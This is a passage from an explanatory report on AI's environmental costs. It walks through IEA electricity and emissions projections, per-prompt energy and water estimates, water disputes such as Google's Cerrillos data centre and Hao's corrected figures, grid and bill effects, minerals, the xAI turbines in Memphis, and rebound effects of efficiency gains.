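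China's approach makes a different kind of restraint, going without existing AI tools in industry, look more costly. The IEA thinks these tools can cut energy costs by 3 to 10 per cent in industries such as steel and aluminium, where profit margins are thin, so a country whose factories went without them could lose business to one whose factories used them. Safety advocates can largely avoid this problem because the agreements they propose leave such tools alone. Degrowth advocates who want to cap a country's total computing would have to reserve a share for its factories or accept that some of the work will move abroad.

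## How much electricity AI uses and what it emits

A government that wanted to cap computing, or plan for more of it, would first need to know how much electricity data centres use. Nobody measures the world total directly, so researchers have to estimate it. Critics and supporters of AI both rely heavily on figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

### The present total and the projection for 2030

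The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the agency's main 2026 report on AI, puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough for about 95,000 American homes for a year. The total includes email, online banking and video streaming as well as AI. Data centres' electricity use grew 17 per cent in 2025, while the world's grew 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres that specialise in AI used 50 per cent more than the year before.

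The agency expects the total to reach 950 TWh by 2030, with use by AI-focused data centres tripling. Its *World Energy Outlook*, from November 2026, attributes three quarters of the growth to AI, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Викиди вуглецю від дата-центрів для ШІ зростуть на 70% до 2030 року* (2026). Together, these figures give a rough idea of AI's present share:

growth of all data centres = 950 − 485 = 465 TWh

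AI's part of that growth = ¾ × 465 ≈ 350 TWh

Tripling adds twice the original amount, so an increase of 350 TWh means AI-focused data centres must have used about 175 TWh in 2025. That is a little over a third of the data centre total, and by 2030 their share would be more than half. The split between AI and other uses isn't exact, because ordinary data centres also run some AI.

Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the *Outlook* raises its projection for 2030 slightly, to about 1,000 TWh. InternetUA gives the increase from the present total as 350 TWh, which is too little to double it. That figure matches AI's part of the increase and may originally have described only that part.

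Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the 1,000 TWh figure to the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. Evans explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will keep all their promises.

Companies' plans could take the total higher. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, the IEA counts fewer than 100 large AI projects that together would need 50 gigawatts, about the United Kingdom's peak demand. If they ran at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, almost all of the projected increase. But companies won't finish all of them. The IEA thinks shortages of memory chips, power equipment and grid connections make a much steeper rise before 2030 less likely, though it considers one more plausible after that.

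### How researchers make the estimates

A bottom-up estimate starts with the equipment and adds up what it uses:

electricity = number of chips × power at full load × average load × hours × overhead

If a million AI chips of 1,000 watts each run at 60 per cent of full load, and their buildings need another 20 per cent for cooling and everything else, the total is 6.3 TWh a year. At 80 per cent of full load it would be 8.4 TWh, a third more. Researchers can estimate the number of chips fairly well from manufacturers' sales, but operators rarely disclose the load.

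A top-down estimate starts with a recorded total, such as a power company's sales, and works out how much of it belongs to data centres or to AI. Ireland's statistics office does this with meter readings, and found that data centres used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024. This method includes equipment that a count of chips might miss. But meter readings don't separate AI from other computing, such as video streaming, and a technology company's yearly total usually combines AI with its other operations.

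JRJ reports that the IEA uses satellite images to follow construction at 93 large AI sites. The images help analysts judge how much power a site could draw, but they don't show how heavily its chips are used.

More disclosure would improve all these methods. The IEA notes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI, and it wants companies to report their energy use more systematically. The agency also needs the industry's cooperation. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, by Spencer and Singh, lists employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among its reviewers, along with Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, who has criticised developers for keeping energy figures secret.

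### From one prompt to a gigawatt campus

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its chatbot, Gemini, used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, which would run a microwave oven for less than a second. The figure includes electricity for cooling and for idle machines kept ready for surges in demand.

A bottom-up calculation gives a similar answer. A chatbot reply requires about 100 trillion calculations. A chip capable of 1,000 trillion calculations a second, working at a tenth of that speed, needs one second to do them. If the chip draws 1,000 watts, the reply uses 0.28 watt-hours.

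At Google's figure for energy per prompt, someone who sends 30 prompts a day uses 2.6 kilowatt-hours a year, about what an average American home uses in two hours. Generating that electricity from gas would emit about a kilogram of carbon dioxide, as much as driving a petrol car five kilometres. According to the IEA, if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now.

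But the IEA also finds that making a video, reasoning through a hard problem or running an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Suppose an office worker gives an agent 20 tasks a day, each using 500 times as much energy as a simple text query. Over 230 working days, the tasks would use about 550 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 5 per cent of an American home's yearly use.

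A one-gigawatt campus running at full power uses 8.76 TWh a year, enough to serve either of the following groups:

| Type of use | Electricity per person per year | People one campus could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 text prompts a day | 2.6 kWh | 3.3 billion |
| 20 agent tasks each working day | 550 kWh | 16 million |

A single campus could therefore supply text chat for a large part of humanity, or agents for the workforce of a medium-sized country. If a billion people each sent 30 text prompts a day, those prompts would account for only about 1.5 per cent of the 175 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Most of the rest presumably goes to training, research, video, agents and AI features in other products, although nobody outside the companies knows the proportions.

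Google's median also leaves out the most demanding requests, so researchers need the average to estimate total energy use. If 99 people each send an ordinary prompt and one starts an agent task that uses 1,000 times as much energy, the median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the average is 2.6.

Masley and other sceptics are thus right that nobody should feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question, but that doesn't make the industry's total trivial. The numbers fit the degrowth preference for limiting total use better than they fit advice to send fewer prompts, which would save very little.

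They also support O'Neill and colleagues' observation that better efficiency has not reduced the total. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025.

### How large the total is beside other uses

The world used 28,200 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to IEA forecasts in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres therefore used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, including about 0.6 per cent used by AI-focused ones. In 2030, all data centres would use about 3 per cent. Aluminium smelters already use around 1,000 TWh a year, as much as the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

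Data centres make up a larger share of the growth in electricity demand than of total demand. An increase of 465 to 515 TWh would be 9 or 10 per cent of the extra electricity the world is expected to use by 2030. Most of the rest will go to industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and other appliances. If every AI company stopped building data centres, the world would still need more than nine tenths of the new supply.

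These figures count against claims that AI is the main reason the world needs more electricity. But data centres cluster together, so the global average is a poor guide to any particular grid. JRJ reports that in some of the fastest-growing markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* reports that demand in advanced economies is growing again after 15 years of stagnation, with AI and data centres among the causes. These findings fit Kwet's view that the effects are mostly local or national.

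### What the electricity emits

Data centres emitted 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the world's emissions from energy. Aviation emits about five times as much. Kitson reports that the *World Energy Outlook* projects a 70 per cent rise in data centres' emissions by 2030, which would bring them to more than 300 million tonnes. The IEA projects 350 million tonnes for 2035, around 2 per cent of what it expects all power generation to emit that year.

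Emissions would grow more slowly than electricity use because the electricity supply is getting cleaner. If electricity use doubles while emissions rise 70 per cent, generating each kilowatt-hour emits about 15 per cent less.

The average covers large differences between regions. According to Kitson, gas should supply around 60 per cent of data centres' electricity in the United States by 2030, and coal nearly half in China. In the European Union, renewables should supply around 70 per cent. A coal plant emits a little over twice as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as a gas plant, so the same computation would probably cause nearly twice the emissions in China as in the United States, and much lower emissions in Europe.

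A data centre's emissions depend heavily on its location. This supports the case for cleaner power more than the case for less computing, although clean electricity that a data centre uses is unavailable to others.

### Two ways to count a company's emissions

Companies use two methods to report emissions from the electricity they buy:

location-based emissions = electricity used × average emissions of the local grid

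market-based emissions = electricity not covered by clean-power contracts × emissions of the remaining supply

Suppose a campus uses 8 TWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 3.2 million tonnes. If its owner has contracts for 6 TWh of wind power, the market-based method counts only the remaining 2 TWh, and reported emissions fall to about 0.8 million tonnes. With contracts for all 8 TWh, the owner could report zero emissions even if the servers ran on fossil-fuel power when the wind dropped.

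Google's figure of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per text prompt relies on market-based accounting. If a gas power station had supplied the prompt's 0.24 watt-hours, it would have emitted about 0.1 grams. Both numbers are tiny, but they give very different totals when multiplied by trillions of prompts.

Under the market-based method, a company can report lower emissions if it finances clean power, which the location-based method ignores. But the company also gets full credit for a contract with a wind farm that would have been built anyway. Neither method measures how much a data centre adds to emissions, so a company's claim to run on renewable power is not evidence that its data centres added none. Estimating the increase requires working out which power stations ran more because of the new demand and which clean ones would not otherwise exist. Such estimates are uncertain because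 they depend on how the grid would have run without the data centre, which nobody can observe.

### Manufacturing and a shrinking carbon budget

Most of these figures leave out embodied emissions, which come from making servers and constructing buildings. Vanderbauwhede (2026), in *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres*, adds them to scenarios from the IEA and the consultancy McKinsey, and lets the emissions from making a server vary over time, whereas earlier models held them constant. Replacing chips every few years increases embodied emissions, and running a data centre on clean power does not remove them.

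Projections depend heavily on how fast the industry grows. Vanderbauwhede writes in *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* that, in the worst case, AI data centres alone could use up the world's entire carbon dioxide budget for 2040, with embodied emissions of the same order as those from electricity. This case assumes far more data centre construction than the IEA's central projection, so it is better read as a warning about the industry's ambitions than as a forecast.

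Udinmwen (2026) reports another high estimate in *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030*. Mexico emits more than 400 million tonnes a year. If American AI data centres matched that, they would emit more than the IEA expects from all the world's data centres, so the two projections can't both be right. Udinmwen also reports that orders for gas turbines are backed up until 2032, so companies may struggle to build enough gas plants for the higher projection to come true.

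Vanderbauwhede's comparison with a carbon budget is useful even without the worst case. If the world emitted 35 billion tonnes a year, 350 million tonnes from data centres would be 1 per cent. If other industries cut their emissions until the world total was 3.5 billion, the same 350 million would be 10 per cent. The strongest support the emissions figures give to degrowth critics is that a growing industry will take up a growing share of the remaining emissions as the world tries to reach zero. People who call AI's emissions negligible usually compare them only with today's total.

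Vanderbauwhede also argues that expected demand from AI leads power companies to keep fossil fuel plants open and build new ones. JRJ provides some evidence for this, reporting that the IEA now expects governments in Southeast Asia to rely on coal for longer than it previously thought, and attributing the delay to new demand from cooling and computing. AI is one of several causes, and the figures don't separate its effect from that of air conditioners.

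### Strain on power grids

AI data centres make it harder for a power grid to match supply with demand from moment to moment. During model training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange data, so their power use rises and falls together. The IEA finds that the load from an AI data centre's servers can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. By 2027 a single rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

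Batteries can smooth these swings. The agency thinks data centres could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. With the right incentives, owners could also use them to support the grid when demand is high elsewhere.

A data centre can take much less time to build than a power line or a large power station, and developers often ask for a bigger connection than they initially need. A grid company may therefore build too much if it plans for every request in full, or have too little capacity if it waits.

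Some American data centre developers are planning their own gas plants. The IEA calculates that a site would need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand to keep the power reliable, so a 1,000-megawatt data centre would need 1,300 to 1,700 megawatts of gas generators. Only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. Exhaust from the generators affects people nearby.

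Operators could also connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to use less power at busy times. They can delay training and other work without a deadline for an hour, but they usually can't interrupt a customer's chatbot.

### What data centres do to household bills

New demand can raise or lower the price of electricity. Much of a household's bill pays for power stations and lines that cost about the same whether or not people use them fully:

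fixed cost per kilowatt-hour = yearly cost of plants and lines ÷ electricity sold

Suppose a power company spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 TWh, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre buys 2 TWh. If the existing equipment can supply it, the company spreads the same $1 billion over 12 TWh and the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents. If the company needs another $400 million a year for new plants and lines, the fixed cost rises to 11.7 cents for all customers.

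The best evidence of harm comes from PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. The cost of these payments rose from $2.2 billion for the year beginning in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later cost to existing and expected data centres. That $9.3 billion is about $140 for each of the roughly 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it.

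Yet researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise less in US states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024. This is partly because states with growing demand could spread fixed costs over more sales. But many grids had spare capacity in those years, after a long period of flat demand. The result may not hold where data centres have since used up that capacity, as PJM's auction suggests.

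Electricity prices have also risen for reasons other than data centres. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that disruption to gas supplies from the war in the Middle East has raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. A family whose bill rose in 2026 can't tell from the bill alone how much a nearby data centre added.

Campaigners therefore have good evidence that data centres have raised costs in part of the United States, but not that they do so everywhere. ITIF's claim that market rules determine the effect is also largely right, provided that governments change the rules. In 2025 regulators in Ohio let the utility AEP Ohio charge large new data centres for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less. The rule makes other customers less likely to pay for lines that a half-empty data centre doesn't need,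 but it doesn't limit how much electricity a full one can use.

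## Water, minerals and the places that bear the costs

Water is harder to move over long distances than electricity, so a data centre depends on the rivers, wells and pipes around it. It can leave a town short of water even if the whole industry uses a tiny part of the country's supply. Estimates of water use are also less reliable than those for electricity. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, found only 31 large-scale studies since 2015, nine tenths of them from 2023 or later. Estimates of the US total can differ about 24-fold depending on the choices analysts commonly make.

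### What counts as using water

Withdrawal means taking water from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, usually because it evaporates:

consumption = withdrawal − discharge

Some power stations withdraw more than 200 litres of water per kilowatt-hour but consume less than 5, returning nearly all of it slightly warmer. A data centre's cooling tower needs much less water but evaporates most of it. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that American data centres evaporate about 75 per cent of the water they withdraw. The average for other customers of public water systems is 12 per cent, since most of their water returns through the sewers. Co-author Shaolei Ren's group at the University of California, Riverside, has produced many of the best-known estimates of AI's water use.

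Cooling is the most visible use of water, but power stations also use it to generate electricity for data centres, and factories use it to make the chips. Cooling matters most to a town because the water usually comes from the drinking supply, while power stations mostly use water that nobody would drink. Data centres avoid salty water because it corrodes the equipment, but Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly use treated wastewater.

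Chip factories need vast amounts of ultrapure water, but little information exists about how much of it to attribute to AI. Han and colleagues cite a study in which the supply chain accounted for over 99 per cent of one large technology company's water footprint. Most estimates of AI's water use leave out the supply chain because the data are so incomplete, and they may therefore miss the largest part of the total.

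### Saving water or saving electricity

Developers often promise that a new data centre will have "closed-loop" cooling, which recirculates the same liquid past the chips. Masanet estimates that filling the loop in a 100-megawatt data centre takes only 0.5 to 1.5 million litres of water, the amount three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

A data centre's closed cooling loop only carries heat out of the room. Outdoors, a cooling tower releases that heat by evaporating water, while a dry cooler uses moving air, which saves water but generally takes more electricity. A site can therefore have a closed loop indoors and a cooling tower outdoors. Han and colleagues describe a new closed-loop data centre whose owner has still reserved 30 million litres of water a day for the hottest weather.

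A mostly dry-cooled data centre in Nevada needs 6 to 10 per cent more electricity for the same computing than one the same company cools by evaporation. The gap widens in hot weather. A technology company building in Louisiana says evaporative cooling will cut its electricity demand there by 25 to 35 per cent when the grid is under most strain.

Suppose a data centre uses 1 TWh of electricity a year and evaporates one litre of water per kilowatt-hour, or a billion litres. Dry cooling would save that water but might raise electricity use by 8 per cent, or 80 million kilowatt-hours, about what 7,600 American homes use in a year. In *I might have found the specific way*, Masley quotes a US average of 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour for the water consumed in power generation. At that rate, generating the extra electricity would consume about 250 million litres. The net saving would be 750 million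 litres, about 18 per cent of the 4.1 billion that the site and its power stations would consume without dry cooling. Dry cooling is therefore probably worthwhile in a desert with plenty of solar power, but probably not beside a large river where the extra electricity comes from coal.

Newer AI equipment may make the choice easier. If the liquid can reach the chips at 45°C, a dry cooler works efficiently until outside air reaches about 40°C, which Masanet says few places exceed for long. But fans still cool about a fifth of the equipment in many liquid-cooled racks, and that part needs cooler air.

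### How much water American data centres use

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which prepares the US government's estimates, calculated that American data centres evaporated about 66 billion litres of water for cooling in 2023. It attributed about 800 billion more to the power stations that supplied them. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports that Harvard researchers studied 472 large data centres and estimated their water footprint at about 300 billion litres a year, with about 75 billion for cooling and 225 billion for electricity. The two estimates are similar for cooling but differ widely for electricity.

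Hydropower is one likely reason for differences of this size. Water evaporates from the reservoir behind a dam, and analysts must decide whether to count all the evaporation or only what the dam has added. If the reservoir also supplies farms and prevents floods, they must decide how much of the evaporation to attribute to electricity. Masanet shows that these two decisions can change the American figure for hydropower from 4.3 litres per kilowatt-hour to 84.

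Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who has worked on Berkeley Lab's estimates, told Undark (2025) he is increasingly convinced that water used at power stations shouldn't count towards a data centre's total, because people don't count it for other industries. That rule is fair for comparing a data centre with a golf course, but it would mislead anyone choosing a cooling system, because dry cooling would appear to use no water.

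The choice of total makes as much difference. Willison's *The AI water issue is fake* quotes Masley's figure that data centres accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the fresh water the United States consumed in 2023. Han and colleagues project that by 2030 they could account for 4 to 7 per cent of what customers of public water systems consume. These figures are compatible because the national total includes farms, which consume enormous amounts of water, whereas most customers of a public system return nearly all the water they use. The projection also assumes that data centres don't become more water-efficient. If they used 10 per cent less water each year for the same computing, the projected share could fall by half.

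### The bottle of water

The most famous figure in this dispute comes from a 2024 Washington Post report, produced with Ren's group, that ChatGPT used about half a litre of water to write one email. Fortune restated the figure as 27 litres a year for someone who sends one such email a week.

The basic calculation is simple:

water per prompt = electricity per prompt × (cooling water per kWh + power-station water per kWh)

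Google's median text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. That amounts to about one millilitre of water if each kilowatt-hour takes 1.1 litres for cooling and 3.1 litres for generation. The cooling figure is near the top of the range that Han and colleagues found among 12 companies. At the same rates, an email would need about 120 watt-hours to use half a litre, which is 500 times as much electricity as Google's prompt uses.

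Ren told Masley in May 2026 that the 2024 estimate no longer describes current systems. He now estimates that an average chatbot query uses about 15 millilitres of water, including about 5 in the data centre. Sam Altman of OpenAI has given a figure of a third of a millilitre, or a fifteenth of a teaspoon, but did not explain what an "average" query was or whether he had included training. Even the highest of these figures is too small to matter to anyone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question.

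Masley argues more broadly that critics single out AI while ignoring industries that use far more water. The United States has 16,000 golf courses. If each used 100,000 gallons a day, the low end of Undark's range, together they would use over six times Masley's total for all American data centres. Undark accepts the comparison but suggests that people who object to AI's water use often object to AI itself and don't think it is worth any water. This may be why better figures have not ended the argument.

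### A thousandfold error

In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (November 2025), Masley reported a much larger mistake in *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao had written that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district on the edge of Santiago, Chile, could use over a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Masley pointed out that this comparison implied each resident used about 0.2 litres a day, less than people need to drink.

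The error came from a government document that labelled cubic metres as litres. Hao (2025) confirmed it, thanked Masley and corrected the book. Residents had used 5.1 billion litres in 2019, and Google's filing allowed for 169 litres a second, or 5.3 billion litres a year. The corrected text says the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

Hao also corrected a sentence saying that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The sentence cited Ren's group, but the group had projected that amount for withdrawal, most of it by power stations. It projected about a tenth as much consumption, and Masley calculates that only about 3 per cent of Hao's figure would be drinking water used in data centres. Masley praised Hao for making both corrections.

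They still disagree about Cerrillos, because 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw. Masley found that a Google site in Oregon with a similar limit had used about a fifth of it over a year. He also thinks the right comparison is with the whole municipal water system, which serves about 650,000 people and supplied 54 billion litres in 2019.

| Water drawn by the data centre | Compared with use by Cerrillos residents | Compared with the municipal system's supply |
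|---|---|---|
| The maximum, all year | 105% | 10% |
| A fifth of the maximum | 21% | 2% |

Masley rounds the last figure up to 3 per cent. Hao defends using the maximum because researchers haven't agreed on how much to deduct, and because companies can ask for more later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to increase the permitted water use of three existing data centres by 48 per cent, citing hotter weather.

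Masley is probably closer on yearly use. Hao assumes that the site draws water at its highest rate all year, whereas Han and colleagues find that a data centre often uses six times as much water on its busiest day as on an average day. But that difference also gives a water company good reason to care about the maximum, since it has to meet demand on the busiest day.

### What happened in Cerrillos

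Chilean regulators approved a Google data centre in 2020, and residents challenged the decision. In February 2024 the environmental court found that the project's assessment had left out the effect of climate change on the Santiago Central Aquifer, which supplies a large part of the city's population (Belaich, 2026, *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*). Google withdrew the project and started again with an air-cooled design.

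This removed the main objection, but the conflict continued over diesel. In August 2026, civil society groups asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand that Chile explain changes to its environmental rules. Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*, reports that one change raised the fuel-storage limit to 1,000 tonnes and another altered the requirements for power lines. The groups say the government tailored the changes to data centres, and that the $200 million Google project can now go ahead without a full assessment.

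In October the regulator confirmed that the project didn't need an environmental assessment, according to BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026). It reasoned that the site's 44 diesel engines would only provide backup power, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026). A month later, opponents told regional councillors that they feared noise, extra heat and diesel leaking into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026).

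Google never built the water-cooled version at Cerrillos, so the case is one of risk rather than measured damage. Residents won a change in the design. The case also shows why a company's promise to save water may not satisfy neighbours, who still have to live beside its engines and fuel tanks.

Chile has 36 data centres operating and 34 more planned, mostly on the outskirts of Santiago. In Quilicura, north of the city, a protected wetland of 468 hectares has been drying out. Blue Community's *Wetland but no Water* (2026) shares a report that the data centre boom is worsening Chile's long drought there, but it does not measure how much water the data centres have taken from the wetland. The drought began more than a decade before the AI boom, and other industries also use water. To work out the data centres' share, researchers would need many years of groundwater levels and a record of every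 large user's withdrawals.

Such records are often hard to get. In Oregon, a city fought a newspaper in court for months in 2022 to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. Google now publishes water use figures for its sites.

### Pipes for the hottest day

In the United States, many towns could supply a data centre for most of the year but not in a heatwave. A water company has to build treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the busiest day:

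capacity needed = average daily use × peaking factor

A data centre that uses an average of one million litres of water a day, but six times that at its peak, needs a daily supply capacity of six million litres. It may therefore report modest annual use while taking up most of a town's spare capacity.

Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of computing with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak supply of about 2 to 9.5 million litres of water a day. In the government's most recent national survey, from 2006, water systems serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people had average spare treatment capacity of 3.2 million litres a day. The researchers doubt that much has changed since then, because towns usually expand their systems only as their populations grow.

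When a developer asked for 23 million litres a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water." In Wisconsin, a developer requested 4.5 million litres a day from a town with less than 7.6 million to spare, which led to upgrades costing the developer more than $100 million. The developer has said the water is for fighting fires, although earlier reports said it was for cooling. In Virginia, county officials noted that supplying more water to one project would leave less for other communities and harm their development.

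US data centres could need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if they don't use water more efficiently. New York City uses about 3.8 billion litres a day. Han and colleagues value the new capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion, a small sum for the AI industry but a very large one for a small town's water company. Even with funding, new supply takes time to build. One data centre in Indiana may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when a new supply should be ready.

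These projections and planning decisions don't show that households have already gone without water. Masley says he has found no case of a data centre harming access to water in the United States. That is consistent with Han and colleagues' account, because a water authority prevents a shortage when it refuses a request or makes the developer pay for new pipes. The danger is greatest where officials sign the contract without knowing peak demand.

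### From the mine to the scrapyard

AI hardware begins as ore. Miners dig up copper for cables and rare earths for the magnets in cooling fans. Refiners separate and purify the metals, and chip factories combine very pure silicon with small amounts of many other elements. Gallium and germanium go into advanced circuits. Manufacturers assemble the chips into servers, which data centre operators start replacing a few years later.

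Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, gives the IEA's projections for data centres in 2030:

| Material | Data centres' yearly use | Share of world demand |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | More than 500,000 tonnes | Up to about 2% |
| Silicon | 75,000 tonnes | Up to about 2% |
| Gallium | No tonnage given | More than 10% |

These figures cover all data centres, and AI-focused sites should account for a little over half of data centres' electricity use by 2030. If copper use follows the same pattern, AI would account for about 1 per cent of world copper demand. Electric cars, wind turbines and the power grid need far more, so electrification will probably be a much bigger reason than AI for opening new copper mines in the next few years. AI is not a main cause of copper mining, but critics who list the minerals it uses without giving these shares make it look like a main cause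 of mining.

AI accounts for a small share of demand for most minerals, but a single very large data centre can still contain nearly as much copper as a medium-sized mine produces in a year. AI's share of gallium demand is larger, and producers can't simply open a gallium mine when demand rises, because they obtain the metal mainly as a by-product of refining aluminium ore.

China refines 80 to 90 per cent of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, and it has since restricted tungsten, indium and several other metals. Prices of many of them have risen sharply. Governments treat the concentration of refining in China as a security issue, but it also means that much of the pollution from refining occurs there, far from most users of American chatbots. This partly fits the theory of ecologically unequal exchange.

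Many accounts of AI's supply chain mention the Democratic Republic of the Congo because it mines most of the world's cobalt. Some of the miners are children, and many dig by hand in tunnels that can collapse. The harm is severe and well documented. But most cobalt goes into rechargeable batteries for cars and electronics. Data centres use it mainly in some backup batteries, and in tiny amounts in chips. The IEA projections that Van de Graaf cites include no share for cobalt. Conditions in Congo therefore give strong grounds for criticising how companies buy cobalt, but they are weak evidence of how much damage AI adds.

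Even less is known about the waste. A data centre with 1,000 racks, each weighing 1.4 tonnes and replaced every four years, would discard an average of 350 tonnes of equipment a year, or 175 if the racks lasted twice as long. Some old servers are reused, and recyclers can recover the copper fairly easily, but recovering a trace of gallium from inside a chip is much harder. Van de Graaf complains that the industry reports little about its use of minerals, and without such reports nobody can reliably calculate how much AI equipment ends up in dumps or identify who takes it apart.

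### Gas turbines in Memphis

Air pollution from data centres comes partly from distant power stations and partly from on-site engines. Burning gas or diesel produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites research by Ren's group suggesting that by 2030, pollution from American data centres could cause 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 1,300 premature deaths a year. These estimates come from a model that combines expected electricity use with estimates of how pollution spreads and affects health, so they depend on how many data centres companies build and what powers them. About 3 million Americans die each year, so 1,300 deaths would be a very small share, but still a serious harm for an industry to impose on other people.

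The best-known local case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's xAI built a very large data centre near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood. The local grid could not supply enough power quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. AI Now, relying on news reports from spring 2025, says the company ran 35 of them without pollution controls or adequate permits, and that residents had trouble breathing.

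xAI's defenders argued that temporary turbines didn't need the usual permit during their first year. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, which settled the status of those machines without showing whether it had been lawful to run the others before.

It is harder to establish how much the turbines harmed people's health. AI Now gives no air measurements from Boxtown, where residents already lived among other industrial sites. To isolate the turbines' effect, scientists would need readings from before and after the turbines started, on both sides of them and in different winds. The lack of such readings doesn't show that the air was safe, and it is a reason to install monitors and pollution controls before turbines start running, because residents can't collect the missing data later.

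The harm in Boxtown is also more concentrated than a rise in electricity bills, which a power company spreads over millions of customers. The people nearest the turbines breathe the most exhaust, while the benefits of xAI's models go to users and investors worldwide.

### Small shares and severe harm

Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told Undark that AI's water use is not a national crisis in the near term but will be "a big problem" in places that are already short of water. Van de Graaf cites a Bloomberg finding that two thirds of new American data centres since 2022 are in areas of water stress, where demand for water is high compared with supply.

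The most serious cases are likely to involve a hot, dry district that depends on one aquifer, a small water system with little spare capacity, or a neighbourhood beside engines that run every day. In each of these places, a project that barely affects national statistics can use up the margin residents need for a drought or heatwave.

Most of these problems have fairly specific remedies. Han and colleagues want companies to report their peak water use and to pay for as much new water capacity as they take, so that towns keep the same amount for their own growth. Koomey thinks many water prices were set when water was less scarce. American authorities are already responding, and Masanet counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data centres' water since January 2025.

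A company can also protect a dry basin by building somewhere wetter, or improve a neighbourhood's air by connecting to a cleaner grid, without reducing its computing. The evidence on water and local air therefore supports limits on particular sites better than it supports a worldwide cap on AI. Minerals are different, because moving a data centre does not help the people who live near the mines and refineries. Buying fewer chips and keeping them longer would reduce demand for metals wherever the data centre was. But data centres account for only 2 per cent of world copper demand, so most copper mines would keep operating even if every data centre closed.

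## Whether efficiency and AI-driven growth raise total resource use

Better chips, cooling and software let a data centre do the same work with fewer resources. Green-growth economists expect similar improvements across the economy to let GDP rise while resource use falls. Degrowth economists expect growth to cancel out the savings. They often cite the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal.

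### How to measure a rebound

The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that people lose because they use more:

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a company's AI system does 100 tasks a day and uses 100 kilowatt-hours. A new version needs half as much energy per task, so the company expects to save 50 kilowatt-hours. But the new version is also cheaper, and staff start giving it 300 tasks a day. It now uses 150 kilowatt-hours, so the "saving" is minus 50:

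R = 1 − (−50 ÷ 50) = 2, or 200%

At 0 per cent the company would have kept the whole saving, and at 100 per cent it would have lost all of it. Above 100 per cent, total use rises, which economists call backfire.

Most efficiency improvements don't seem to raise total energy use. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes a simulation in which every sector of an economy becomes 5 per cent more energy-efficient. The rebound is 30 per cent at first and 50 per cent in the long run, so energy use still falls by 2.5 per cent. In a similar simulation for Spain, the long-run rebound was 87 per cent.

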